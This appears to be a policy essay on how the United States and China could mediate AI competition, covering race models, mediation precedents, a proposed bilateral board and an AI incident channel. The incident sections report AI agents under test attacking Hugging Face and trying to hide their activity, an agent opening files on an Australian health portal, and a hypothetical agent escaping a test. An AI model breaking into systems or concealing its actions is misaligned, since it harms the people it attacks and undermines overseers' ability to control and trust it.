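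These thresholds depend on the invented payoffs, and four quarters is probably too generous for AI. The formula assumes that the victim can still respond as strongly as before, but American models lead Chinese ones by only about half a year, so a year of secret racing could change who is ahead.

In an example from Fearon, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of later retaliation cannot deter them, because the victim would be dead. Similarly, if a government believed that an AI breakthrough could disarm its rival for good, an agreement would not be safe, however much both sides valued future cooperation. The rival would have to detect the attempt before the breakthrough became usable.

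### How long mediated settlements last

History also suggests that mediators are better at producing agreements than at making them last. *Agreement without peace?* (Beardsley, 2008) examined international crises from 1918 to 2001 and found that mediation helped the parties reach terms they could both accept, but that these agreements tended to be less durable than those reached without it. A mediator may use rewards or pressure to make a deal attractive, but when its influence fades and the parties' demands change, they are left with terms they would not have chosen by themselves. According to Beardsley's later book, *The Mediation Dilemma*, the benefit of mediation runs out after about four and a half years.

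*Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compared three styles of mediation over the same period. A facilitator helps the parties communicate, a formulator proposes terms, and a manipulator uses its own rewards and threats. Manipulation did the most to produce formal agreements and end crises, while facilitation did the most to achieve a lasting reduction in tension.

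Hardly any outside state could bribe or threaten both the United States and China, so a mediator between them would have to rely on facilitation and formulation. It would probably get fewer signed agreements, but those would depend less on the mediator's money or pressure. However, few of the crises in these data involved two powers this large, and none was about AI.

A permanent body avoids part of the problem Beardsley describes because it stays after the signing. The rest of the problem can still arise when the leaders whose rapport supports the truce leave office.

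### When more information makes a race worse

Information can do harm in a technology race as well as help. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found this using a model of two states developing a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state chooses how much to spend on safety, and spending more slows it down. The winner uses the technology, and a low safety level makes a disaster that harms both states more likely.

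The result depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how surely a small lead brings victory. Take the extreme case in which the slightest lead always wins and both states know each other's capabilities. The leader's safety level then equals the gap in capability divided by "enmity", a measure from 0 to 1 of how much a state loses when its rival succeeds, with full safety as the maximum. If enmity is 0.9, a gap of 0.9 lets the leader be completely safe. A gap of 0.45 brings a 50 per cent risk of disaster and a gap of 0.09 a 90 per cent risk. (The gap is in the model's own units, which do not translate into months.)

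States compete less when they learn that their AI capabilities are far apart, but they cut corners to win when they learn that the race is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy when luck plays a large part in the race, but more dangerous when a small lead is highly decisive and enmity is strong.

Two episodes from 1957 illustrate both effects. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built up quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information would have helped in that case, but Sputnik started the space race by giving the United States accurate information that its rival was close or slightly ahead.

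For a US–China body, what the two sides share matters more than how much they share. The measured gap between the two countries' models is small. If both governments also believe that a small lead will be decisive, an exact comparison of their best unreleased systems could push each to cut corners on safety. Accident reports and methods for testing models reveal much less about who is ahead. The body could start by sharing those and leave the ranking to published tests, which already cover released models.

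In the model, states choose less safety when the loser can also cause a disaster. That case seems closer to AI, where laboratories on both sides run risky tests long before anyone has won. If winner and loser contribute equally to the danger, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability, each chooses only 55 per cent of the safety it would choose if only the winner could cause a disaster. Each state bears the full burden of its own caution but loses part of the benefit to the other's carelessness.

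Timing matters as well. In 2020, the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues modelled a race among developers who copy whichever strategy is doing better. When dominance seemed near, developers who ignored safety won, and society was worse off. But developers' interests conflicted with society's only under some combinations of risk and timing, and in a long race it was sometimes better to encourage risk-taking. A body that imposed the same caution on every AI project could therefore give up benefits without preventing much harm.

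### The case against any such body

Some American critics fear that a mediating body would bargain away the US lead in AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants tighter export controls to keep that lead as large as possible. The American broadcaster VOA reports that President Trump also does not want to share the lead with China.

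The race models give this view some support. A leader that knows it is far ahead has room to be careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, finds that a laggard with low capability holds off on deploying them unless it catches up. Both results require a laggard that is weak or far behind, but McGuire himself says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so a lead of that size may not make either side cautious.

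McGuire does not reject talks, either. According to VOA, he thinks they can help both governments understand the risks and build confidence, though he suspects that the modest results of the September summit are close to the most the relationship allows. MacCarthy and Schonander report that he would even accept modest limits on American AI capabilities as part of safety agreements that also constrained China. But he opposes putting export controls on the same agenda. A mediating body could meet that condition by covering only safety, but the dispute over chips would still have no forum.

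Others would rely on deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each state expects its rivals to sabotage any project that might give it dominance, and so does not attempt one. This has an advantage over an agreement because no state has to trust another's promise.

Deterrence still depends on information. A government can sabotage only a project it has found, and it has to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary training run. If it guesses wrong, it starts the conflict it wanted to prevent. The victim must work out whether a failed data centre was sabotaged or had an accident. A direct line and some agreed facts would make both mistakes less likely, so deterrence is a weak argument against having a mediating body. Supporters of such a body also have reason for caution, because Fearon's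 analysis implies that as the advantage of striking first grows, there are fewer settlements that both sides would keep.

Beijing fears that talks would lock in China's inferiority. According to China Focus, the only alternative to self-sufficiency was to accept indefinite American dominance. MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to treat any pressure over its open-weight models as a hidden attempt to hold back its companies. The worry is reasonable even if American negotiators are sincere. A freeze on computing power at today's levels would preserve an American advantage of about seven to one, and a later American government could use it to demand more.

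MacCarthy and Schonander propose a purely technical exchange, which would not lock in China's position but would not restrain a race either. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both can have reason to keep this bargain without outside enforcement. Emery-Xu and colleagues see a similar exchange in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states such as Argentina and Brazil gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. But those states knew they were far behind. China is much closer to the United States in AI, and Washington would have to share technology that Trump wants to keep.

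A more practical safeguard is to make any limits temporary and let either side leave. China would then risk a few years of restraint instead of permanent second place. But the easier an agreement is to leave, the faster inspectors have to detect violations. If each government weights the next quarter at 0.9, restraint can survive a detection time of eight quarters. Adding a 10 per cent chance each quarter that one side will leave reduces the effective weight to 0.81 and the allowable detection time to four quarters.

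## Choosing the mediator, its powers and its staff

The bargains described so far need someone who can hear secrets from both governments and find out quickly whether either is cheating. Washington and Beijing could look for that help in five kinds of institution:

- a bilateral board, on which only American and Chinese officials sit
- a bilateral board with a neutral technical secretariat, a small permanent staff that works for both governments and establishes facts for them
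- a third state that hosts talks or carries proposals
- an international organisation with its own members and charter
- an arbitral tribunal

| Form | Access to secrets | Perceived bias | Speed | Binding force | Survival of a change of leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral board | Low, because each side hears whatever the other says | No outsider to distrust, but no neutral voice either | Fast when leaders want a result | Only what both sides accept | Weak without its own staff |
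| Board with neutral secretariat | Potentially the best, if both sides approve the staff | Low, if both sides approve every appointment | Fast on facts, no faster on decisions | Findings of fact only | Better, because staff and records remain |
| Third state | Good for negotiating positions, poor for technical secrets | Depends on the state's other ties | Fast in a crisis | None | Fair, while the state stays willing |
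| International organisation | Low, because it has many members | High for at least one side in the current cases | Slow | Usually none | Strong |
| Arbitral tribunal | Only the evidence that the parties submit | Low, if both sides help choose the members | Slow, often years | Strong in law | Strong |

A board with a neutral secretariat looks like the best fit for AI. The two governments would keep the decisions, which neither will give up over its frontier models, and could confide in the secretariat. The main doubt is whether their intelligence agencies would let the staff see sensitive information. The board's lack of binding force matters little, because a government that considered a model vital to its security would probably ignore an outsider's ruling.

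### The Board of Technology Stability

The 2026 bodies have no such staff, and none has a stated mandate for chips. In *Proposing a "Board of Technology" to Manage U.S.-China AI Tech Competition* (July 2026), Triolo and Qian suggested a permanent bilateral board whose mandate would include chips. They hoped Trump and Xi would launch it at their September summit, but the leaders agreed on the AI dialogue and the incident channel instead.

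The Board of Technology Stability would have five functions:

1. Assess how a decision about one technology, such as chips, would affect others, such as minerals or biotechnology.
2. Review export controls regularly, so that the technical thresholds keep up with the products.
3. Bring together the testing of frontier models, cybersecurity and protection against biological, chemical and nuclear misuse.
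4. Steady the supply of minerals, chipmaking equipment and cloud services, for example through licences that last several years and assurances that goods will go to civilian users.
5. Run a permanent dialogue in which technical experts raise problems before they turn into political crises.

The board would have political and technical leadership. The political leaders, at cabinet level, would set priorities and oversee the work. Triolo and Qian propose the US Treasury Secretary for the American side. They do not name anyone for the Chinese side, but say the person would need authority over industrial policy, economic policy, AI governance and national security. The technical leader would be a permanent senior figure, independent of any government department, who turns technical analysis into advice that politicians can use. Triolo and Qian do not name a candidate for this post or say whether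 the two countries would share one technical leader or appoint one each.

That last choice matters because two national experts would make the board a better-informed version of the existing talks, while a single expert whom both governments trusted would be close to a neutral secretariat.

Much of the proposal also concerns reorganising the US government. The board would settle disagreements between agencies and pool the expertise of American testing bodies and national laboratories. It would judge export controls partly by whether they preserve the technological lead of America's allies, an aim a Chinese official could hardly share. Washington would therefore need two bodies, one to settle the American position and one to discuss it with China.

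Triolo and Qian do not say how the board would vote, how long a review could take or what would happen if a government ignored the result, all of which would matter in a dispute. Before the American chip rule of 16 November took effect, for example, a working board might have heard Chinese objections and warned the Commerce Department about possible retaliation over minerals. But their design would not have obliged the department to consult the board or wait for its answer.

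A few short rules would help. They could require both political leaders to agree to any decision, give technical staff 30 days to report, and then send any unresolved case to the two presidents. Each government could keep the right to act at once in an emergency if it explained its action to the board afterwards.

The board would also put AI safety and export controls under the same political leaders, which MacCarthy and Schonander advise against. Triolo and Qian have a good reason for combining them, since China answered chip controls with controls on rare earths and magnets. The board could reduce the risk of combining them by giving each subject its own staff and forbidding either country to delay a safety warning because of a trade dispute.

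### A neutral secretariat and the Laxenburg precedent

During the Cold War, in October 1972, scientific organisations from 12 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a neutral technical institution based at Laxenburg, near Vienna. Its first director was the American decision theorist Howard Raiffa, and the chairman of its council was the Soviet official Dzhermen Gvishiani. The two superpowers paid equal shares of the budget.

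The institute's members were scientific organisations, mostly academies, rather than governments. This helped it survive when the Reagan administration cut off American funding in the early 1980s. The US National Academy of Sciences withdrew, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over its membership with private money. The institute's computer model of acid rain later helped European governments negotiate cuts in sulphur pollution.

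IIASA shows that a joint staff can keep working through a period of bad political relations and produce numbers that negotiators accept. But its scientists studied energy, water and pollution and could publish their results, so it does not show that such a staff can handle secrets. A secretariat for AI would have to work with companies' trade secrets and, eventually, with evidence about models that could attack computer networks.

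It could begin with testing methods and accident reports, with company names removed. If that went well, each government could submit test results separately, and the secretariat could tell both only whether the results supported a statement they had agreed in advance. Neither government would then see the other's raw data. (A joint laboratory would go further, because the two countries' scientists would do the testing together.)

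The staff could come from third countries, with each government free to reject any candidate. They would also need a way to stop mediating, since the mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model has to be able to withdraw. The charter could end the secretariat's work on a question after, say, 60 days unless both governments renewed it.

### What a third state can do

Algeria's role in the Iran hostage crisis shows how much a third state can help when two governments will not talk to each other. The United States had broken off relations with Iran in April 1980. From November, Algerian diplomats carried Iran's demands to the Americans, asked them what US law allowed a president to promise, and explained the answers in Tehran. The Algerian government issued the final terms as declarations, which the United States and Iran each accepted, so the two never had to sign a document with each other.

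Algeria also solved the problem of who should move first. The United States transferred nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets to the Algerian central bank's account at the Bank of England. The bank released the money only after Algeria confirmed that the 52 hostages had left Iran. The United States and China face a similar problem when each waits for the other to cut tariffs or resume shipments. A trustee in a third country could, for instance, hold a shipment of magnets until the matching chip licences took effect.

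Washington and Beijing talk to each other, so they need a host and a discreet listener more than a messenger. Switzerland and Singapore are the obvious candidates, although neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly proposed either country as a mediator for AI.

Switzerland has represented American interests in Iran since 1980. The United States and China both accepted Geneva for their AI talks in 2024 and their trade talks in 2025. The city also has many diplomats and technical organisations. But hosting gives a country no influence over what the delegations say, as the mismatched talks of 2024 showed.

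Singapore has closer ties to AI research in both countries. In April 2025 it hosted a conference on AI safety that led to the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries, including China. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, takes this as evidence that third countries can provide a platform acceptable to both sides. That is fair for a meeting of scientists, but mediation between governments would be harder because Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led group that works to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI. Beijing might see Singapore as aligned with the United States because of its membership, though the same membership might lead Washington to trust it more, which would help if Singapore had to persuade the Americans to make a concession.

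Even the choice of a host city can cause a dispute. Chile and Belgium jointly offered to host the secretariat of the new treaty on life in the high seas, and the US State Department welcomed the offer. China's Foreign Ministry replied that the offer broke at least six principles and that the United States, which is not a party to the treaty, had no say in the location, according to Global Times' *US has no say in BBNJ secretariat location, Chinese FM says*. Washington and Beijing could avoid such a dispute by alternating the board's meetings between their capitals and putting only the small technical staff in a third country.

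### International organisations and their sponsors

The World Bank brokered the Indus Waters Treaty, one of the most durable agreements between hostile neighbours. India and Pakistan signed it in 1960 after nearly a decade of talks. The Bank proposed the central bargain, which gave India the three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water from the three western ones. It also organised a fund of about $900 million, much of it from Western governments, for the canals and dams that Pakistan needed to replace its lost supply.

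The treaty created the Permanent Indus Commission, with one commissioner from each country, to exchange river data and meet at least once a year. A technical question that the commissioners could not settle could go to a neutral expert, and a legal dispute could go to a court of arbitration. This system survived the wars of 1965 and 1971.

It began to fail long before India suspended the treaty. In 2016 India asked for a neutral expert to examine two of its hydroelectric projects, while Pakistan wanted a court of arbitration to do so. The Bank paused both requests, then let both go ahead in 2022. India boycotted the court. The commission held its last regular meeting in May 2022, and India asked in 2023 and again in 2024 to renegotiate the treaty.

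After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir, in April 2025, India put the treaty "in abeyance", which its text does not provide for. The World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, said the Bank was only a facilitator and could not intervene. The court ruled in June that it still had jurisdiction, and India rejected the ruling.

The treaty's design deserves respect because it lasted 65 years and failed for reasons unrelated to water. A crisis over Taiwan could similarly end a body for AI. The body's founders could at least decide in advance which procedure comes first and which exchanges, such as safety warnings, continue during a suspension. They could not copy the Bank's fund, because no outsider has enough money to sway the United States and China.

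The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, with no more than two from any country. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, for governments and other interested groups. The panel summarises research and does not recommend policy. That would make it a useful source of published evidence, but it has no mandate to mediate and no access to secret tests.

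Beijing sees no conflict between a central role for the UN and talks with Washington, which its Foreign Ministry called an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak. The United States voted against the appointment of the UN panel's members in February 2026. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government "totally rejects" any global scheme to control superintelligence and urged each country to make its own laws, as Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported. A UN mediator therefore has little chance while this administration lasts. A bilateral board could still use the panel's published findings without giving the UN any authority over the board's work.

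China has also created an organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua reported that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026), but it is unclear whether enough countries have ratified the agreement for it to be in force. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reported a first summit in Beijing, although China's Foreign Ministry still described the organisation as under construction on 9 November.

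WAICO's main purpose is to help developing countries acquire and use AI. The Foreign Ministry linked membership to building countries' AI capabilities and to "digital sovereignty", the idea that each state should choose its own path (*Foreign Minister Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026*). None of this requires WAICO to mediate between great powers.

WAICO would also be a poor choice for that job because American officials would expect little neutrality from it. China proposed WAICO, hosts it and keeps its treaty documents. No G7 or European Union member was among the original signatories, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. At the reported summit, an Iranian official accused the United States and Israel of using AI in an attack that killed 168 students.

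Washington has gone further and tried to keep its partners out. It drafted a letter, first reported by Reuters, warning 35 countries and regions that they could not combine Pax Silica with rival initiatives, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both groups. China replied that states have the right to choose their own partners and that it opposes "bloc confrontation" (Sajid, 2026, *China says nations free to choose AI models*). As more countries have to choose a side, fewer can credibly offer to mediate.

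### What a tribunal could decide

The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal is the best evidence that two hostile states can accept binding decisions. Each government appoints three of its nine members, and those six choose the other three from third countries. If the six cannot agree, an outside appointing authority chooses. Most cases go to a chamber of three, with one member from each group.

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal has finished more than 3,900 cases and awarded over $2.5 billion to American citizens and companies. Iran paid partly because the 1981 settlement put $1 billion of its frozen assets into a security account and obliged it to refill the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million. In 1984, two Iranian members of the tribunal physically attacked a Swedish colleague, but Iran replaced them and the hearings resumed.

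The tribunal's success depended on the kind of dispute it heard. Most claims concerned broken contracts and seized property, so the judges could examine past events and value the loss. The tribunal has been much slower with claims between the two governments, some still open after more than four decades. A similar tribunal could compensate a Chinese company that had paid for computing power it never received, but it could hardly decide whether a new model threatened American security. There is also no pool of frozen money to pay its awards.

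Neither government likes outside judges in matters of security. China rejected the 2016 arbitration ruling on the South China Sea, and the United States refused to accept the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment over Nicaragua. The Bulgarian site Pogled.info (2026) reported in November that a declaration by the leaders of China, Russia and the United States dealt with state consent and the abuse of jurisdiction by courts. China's Foreign Ministry added that no international court should override a state's consent. If the report is right, both governments want to limit the kind of body that could bind them. Arbitration would have to start with commercial claims that both had agreed to submit.

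### Who would sit across from whom

Every form of mediating body depends on finding officials who both understand AI models and can commit their governments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) calls the shortage of such people the "expertise-authority gap". In both capitals, the people who can test frontier models are not the people with the power to decide what happens next.

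CAISI, the American testing centre, has the government's largest group of specialists in testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it examine their models, but these agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot stop a release. It is also vulnerable to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order.

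Other American agencies do other parts of this work. The National Security Agency (NSA) knows the most about offensive cyber operations, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks under top-secret conditions since April 2024. Under the June order, the security agencies must work with CAISI on a classified test of cyber abilities. Developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before releasing it.

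In China, the regulator with power over release is separate from the institutes that do much of the technical work on frontier risks. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires security assessments and registers generative AI services before the public can use them, which CAISI has no power to do, but its main concerns are online content, data and algorithms. The institutes, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, belong to a network called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The network does not test models itself, although some of its members do.

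From the duties that Asia Society describes, the likely pairings would look like this:

| Subject | American side | Chinese side | Where they fail to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leadership | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Vice Premier He Lifeng | Both lead trade talks, and neither runs the main AI agencies |
| Testing frontier models | CAISI | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other CnAISDA members | A government agency would face a network of institutes |
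| Release of models | No agency with general authority | Cyberspace Administration | Only China has a regular approval system |
| Cyber threats | NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Cyber Director | Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Several of these agencies spy on or investigate the other country |
| Nuclear and biological misuse | Energy Department and health agencies | National Health Commission, for biology | Chinese institutes do not appear to run comparable classified tests |
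| Chip and mineral exports | Bureau of Industry and Security | Ministry of Commerce | China's planning commission can step in over the ministry in sensitive cases |
| Diplomacy | State Department | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Neither can give orders to the technical agencies |

The problem extends to China's top leaders. He Lifeng handles finance and the trade talks with the United States, but another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has influence over the internet regulator and the security services. None of them is quite the political leader Triolo and Qian want. Bessent has Trump's confidence, but the Treasury has little experience with AI and his own staff is small.

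Model testing is the most useful area in which to start matching American and Chinese staff. Washington could appoint career scientists from CAISI and the Energy Department's laboratories, who are more likely than political appointees to stay after an election. Beijing could name one or two institutes to represent the network and give them direct contact with the Cyberspace Administration. It should probably not choose the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, because Washington put it on an export blacklist in 2025. The security agencies could advise from their own capitals, because an officer from the NSA or the Ministry of State Security in the meetings would make the other side more guarded.

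Even well-matched experts may disagree about what the work involves. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, which officials in Washington can easily interpret as a request for American technology. Beijing sees the close ties between CAISI and American laboratories as a sign that the companies are part of the national-security state. This is another reason to have a neutral secretariat compare results, so that neither side has to give its models to the other.

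The staffing of the incident channel is just as uncertain. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, as of mid-November, public statements did not identify who would answer a warning.

### What unofficial dialogues have produced

Many people who could staff a technical body already know each other from "Track 2" dialogues, in which experts meet without government authority. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began the longest-running series on AI in October 2019. It has had twelve rounds, with delegations of nearly 40 experts, and private foundations pay for it. China Focus reports that the rounds continued through the pandemic and two changes of American president.

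The most concrete result is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms used in national security. The two institutions published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. It lets negotiators see where the definitions differ without requiring the two sides to agree on one. The two governments use different names even for their dialogue, so the glossary could prevent a good deal of confusion.

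A separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has brought together leading computer scientists five times since October 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants from both countries agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. The scientists could agree partly because their signatures did not bind any government or company.

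The dialogues have had much less effect on policy. The US standards institute has no formal way to bring the glossary's definitions into its work, and the Americans who attend these meetings mostly have little contact with those who advise Congress on competition with China. Asia Society found that American officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers. Chinese participants are often closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but makes it harder for Americans to tell their personal views from official ones.

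Li proposes that the American standards institute and its Chinese counterpart, the committee TC260, each appoint someone to follow the unofficial talks. This would cost little and need no treaty. The glossary would be a good trial because officials could adopt a definition, reject it or explain why their own differs.

*Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) recommends bringing more engineers and company experts into the talks and having American national laboratories help run them. Sandia National Laboratories published the paper and runs one of the centres it recommends, so it has an interest in the idea. Still, laboratory scientists could fill a gap. They understand technical monitoring, work close to government, and can discuss a testing method with Chinese colleagues long before either government is ready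 to negotiate over it.

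## Warning each other of AI incidents

An AI accident that crosses a border can look like an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and might have only minutes to decide how to respond, while the company might not yet know its agent had escaped. The incident channel would let the US government quickly explain what had happened, or the Chinese government if the agent were Chinese.

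Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September that the two countries warn each other of AI incidents. His proposal left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's report on the meeting, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Trump and Xi accepted it within a week but have since published almost nothing about how it would work.

| Step | What the governments have said | What remains undecided |
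|---|---|---|
| Company reports at home | Washington is designing a reporting system; Beijing has called for safety tests and controls | Which companies must report, to whom and how soon |
| Threshold for telling the other side | Bessent speaks of "serious incidents"; Beijing has published no definition | What counts as serious |
| Staffed contact point | Nothing published | Which agencies answer, and at what hours |
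| Message format | Nothing published | What each warning must contain |
| Authentication | Nothing published | How each side proves that a message is genuine |
| Reply time | Bessent expects prompt warnings | Whether the receiver must reply, and by when |
| Regular tests | Nothing published | How often, and who takes part |
| Review after use | Nothing published | Whether the AI dialogue or a separate group does it |

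### Reporting at home

A government can warn another only about the AI incidents it knows of. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of leading AI companies, distinguishes informal, continuous information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government authority after a specific event. A warning channel between the United States and China needs incident reporting, because officials have to learn of incidents even when a company would rather keep them quiet.

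No federal law in the United States specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, according to Lee and Hedlin's October essay, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. Bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. The voluntary White House accord of September commits its signatories to find and fix safety problems but sets no deadline for reporting them to a regulator. A new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, is designing a reporting system but cannot itself make companies use it.

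Some US states have gone further. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Starting in January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. But these deadlines start only when the company discovers the incident, and most reports go to state officials, who have no channel for contacting the Chinese government.

The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but some of the agencies with that power lack technical skill, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian version of the same essay. The research institutes that have the skill cannot demand to see a company's most advanced models or internal logs.

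An incident in July 2026 shows how long detection and reporting can take. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. VOA reports that the agents also tried to conceal their activity. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July.

In the other case, an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government health-data portal on 18 June. The government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI said it had no evidence that individual records had been accessed, according to EconoTimes.

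Neither event involved China, but suppose both targets had been Chinese and Washington had learned of the first on 20 July and the second on 10 September. The table compares an instant line with one that needs 48 hours' notice.

| | Hugging Face | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|
| Incident begins | 11 July | 18 June |
| Washington can first explain it | 20 July | 10 September |
| Warning arrives over an instant line | 20 July | 10 September |
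| Warning arrives over a line needing 48 hours' notice | 22 July | 12 September |
| Warning arrives if detection and reporting at home take one day and the line is instant | 12 July | 19 June |

The better line between the capitals saves two days in each case, while faster detection and reporting save eight days in the first case and 83 in the second. The two governments therefore cannot warn each other quickly unless companies and regulators detect and report incidents quickly.

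The channel could help with detection if it carried questions as well as warnings. If Beijing had asked on 16 July whether an American system was responsible for the attack, Washington could have asked every frontier laboratory to check its logs. At best, it would have had the answer four days sooner. For this to work, each government would need the authority to demand an answer from its companies within hours.

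### Choosing a threshold

Companies will report more incidents to their own government than are worth a warning to the other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American proposal in September covered AI incidents that count as national security threats. A duty officer could not decide from that criterion alone whether to send a warning.

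Experts have suggested more precise tests. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would first separate accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks. She says both leaders should quickly be told about anything affecting nuclear command systems or infrastructure of similar importance.

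*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh published soon after the Beijing summit in May, defines an incident more narrowly. Its definition covers only distinct events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines.

The choice would have made a difference in 2026. Had the two targets been Chinese, the tests would have given these results:

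| Threshold | Hugging Face | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an agent (Triolo) | Warn | Warn |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Unclear | Do not warn |
| Danger that needs an urgent, large-scale response (Elmgren and Koh) | Unclear | Do not warn |

Triolo's test covers both events, but it could overwhelm the contact points with trivial cases as companies deploy more agents. Chan's test reserves the line for emergencies, but the harm may come at the end of an incident, when a warning is least useful. For example, an agent may have entered a hospital's network but not yet shut anything down.

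The two governments could use both tests, sending an urgent alert when serious harm has happened or looks likely, and a routine notice within, say, 72 hours for other unauthorised access. The routine notices would also give the staff regular work between emergencies.

Bessent has described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. But it is hard to say whose model is involved when a criminal in a third country runs a Chinese open-weight model on rented American chips. Under a simpler rule, whichever government first learns of the danger would send the warning. This would also cover a hypothetical case in Ruhl's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), in which China discovers that a third country's AI system is trying to enter critical infrastructure.

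### Accidents and deliberate attacks

Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to dangers that both countries share, such as malfunctions, theft of a model by criminals and loss of control. They would handle clearly hostile acts by a state elsewhere, partly for practical reasons. A government has an interest in reporting its own accident, because silence might provoke retaliation, but it will not announce its own attack. Proving who ordered an attack also takes time and may expose intelligence sources. If every warning started an argument about blame, officials would soon stop sending them.

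The cause of an AI incident may be unknown for the first few hours. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a hotline on which a government could describe unusual AI activity as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The last category is essential because a government that could report only confirmed accidents would have to wait for an investigation to end, and by then the other side might have responded.

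Each country's automated defences might react to suspicious traffic from the other. Jiang warns that one side may mistake a defensive response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understands what started it. An early message that says "we are investigating and have ordered no attack" would give the other government a reason to wait an hour before retaliating, even though it would not establish what happened.

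If the evidence later points to a deliberate attack, the contact points should pass the case to diplomats or military commanders but keep the technical line open, because the victim still needs to know whether the activity has stopped.

### Who answers, and why some calls went unanswered

The United States and China already have emergency phone lines. They set up a hotline between their capitals in 1998 and added the Defense Telephone Link between their militaries in 2008. Ruhl cites a reported success in 2020, when American officials learned that China feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American military officer, reassured his Chinese counterpart that none was coming.

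According to Elmgren and Koh, China did not answer the hotline after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in 2001. In February 2023, shortly after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined. China's defense ministry said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

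The telephones worked in all these cases. China stayed silent partly to show its anger. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, Beijing cancelled several sets of military talks and left the defence line unused. The 2020 call was easier for China to take because it wanted to hear the message.

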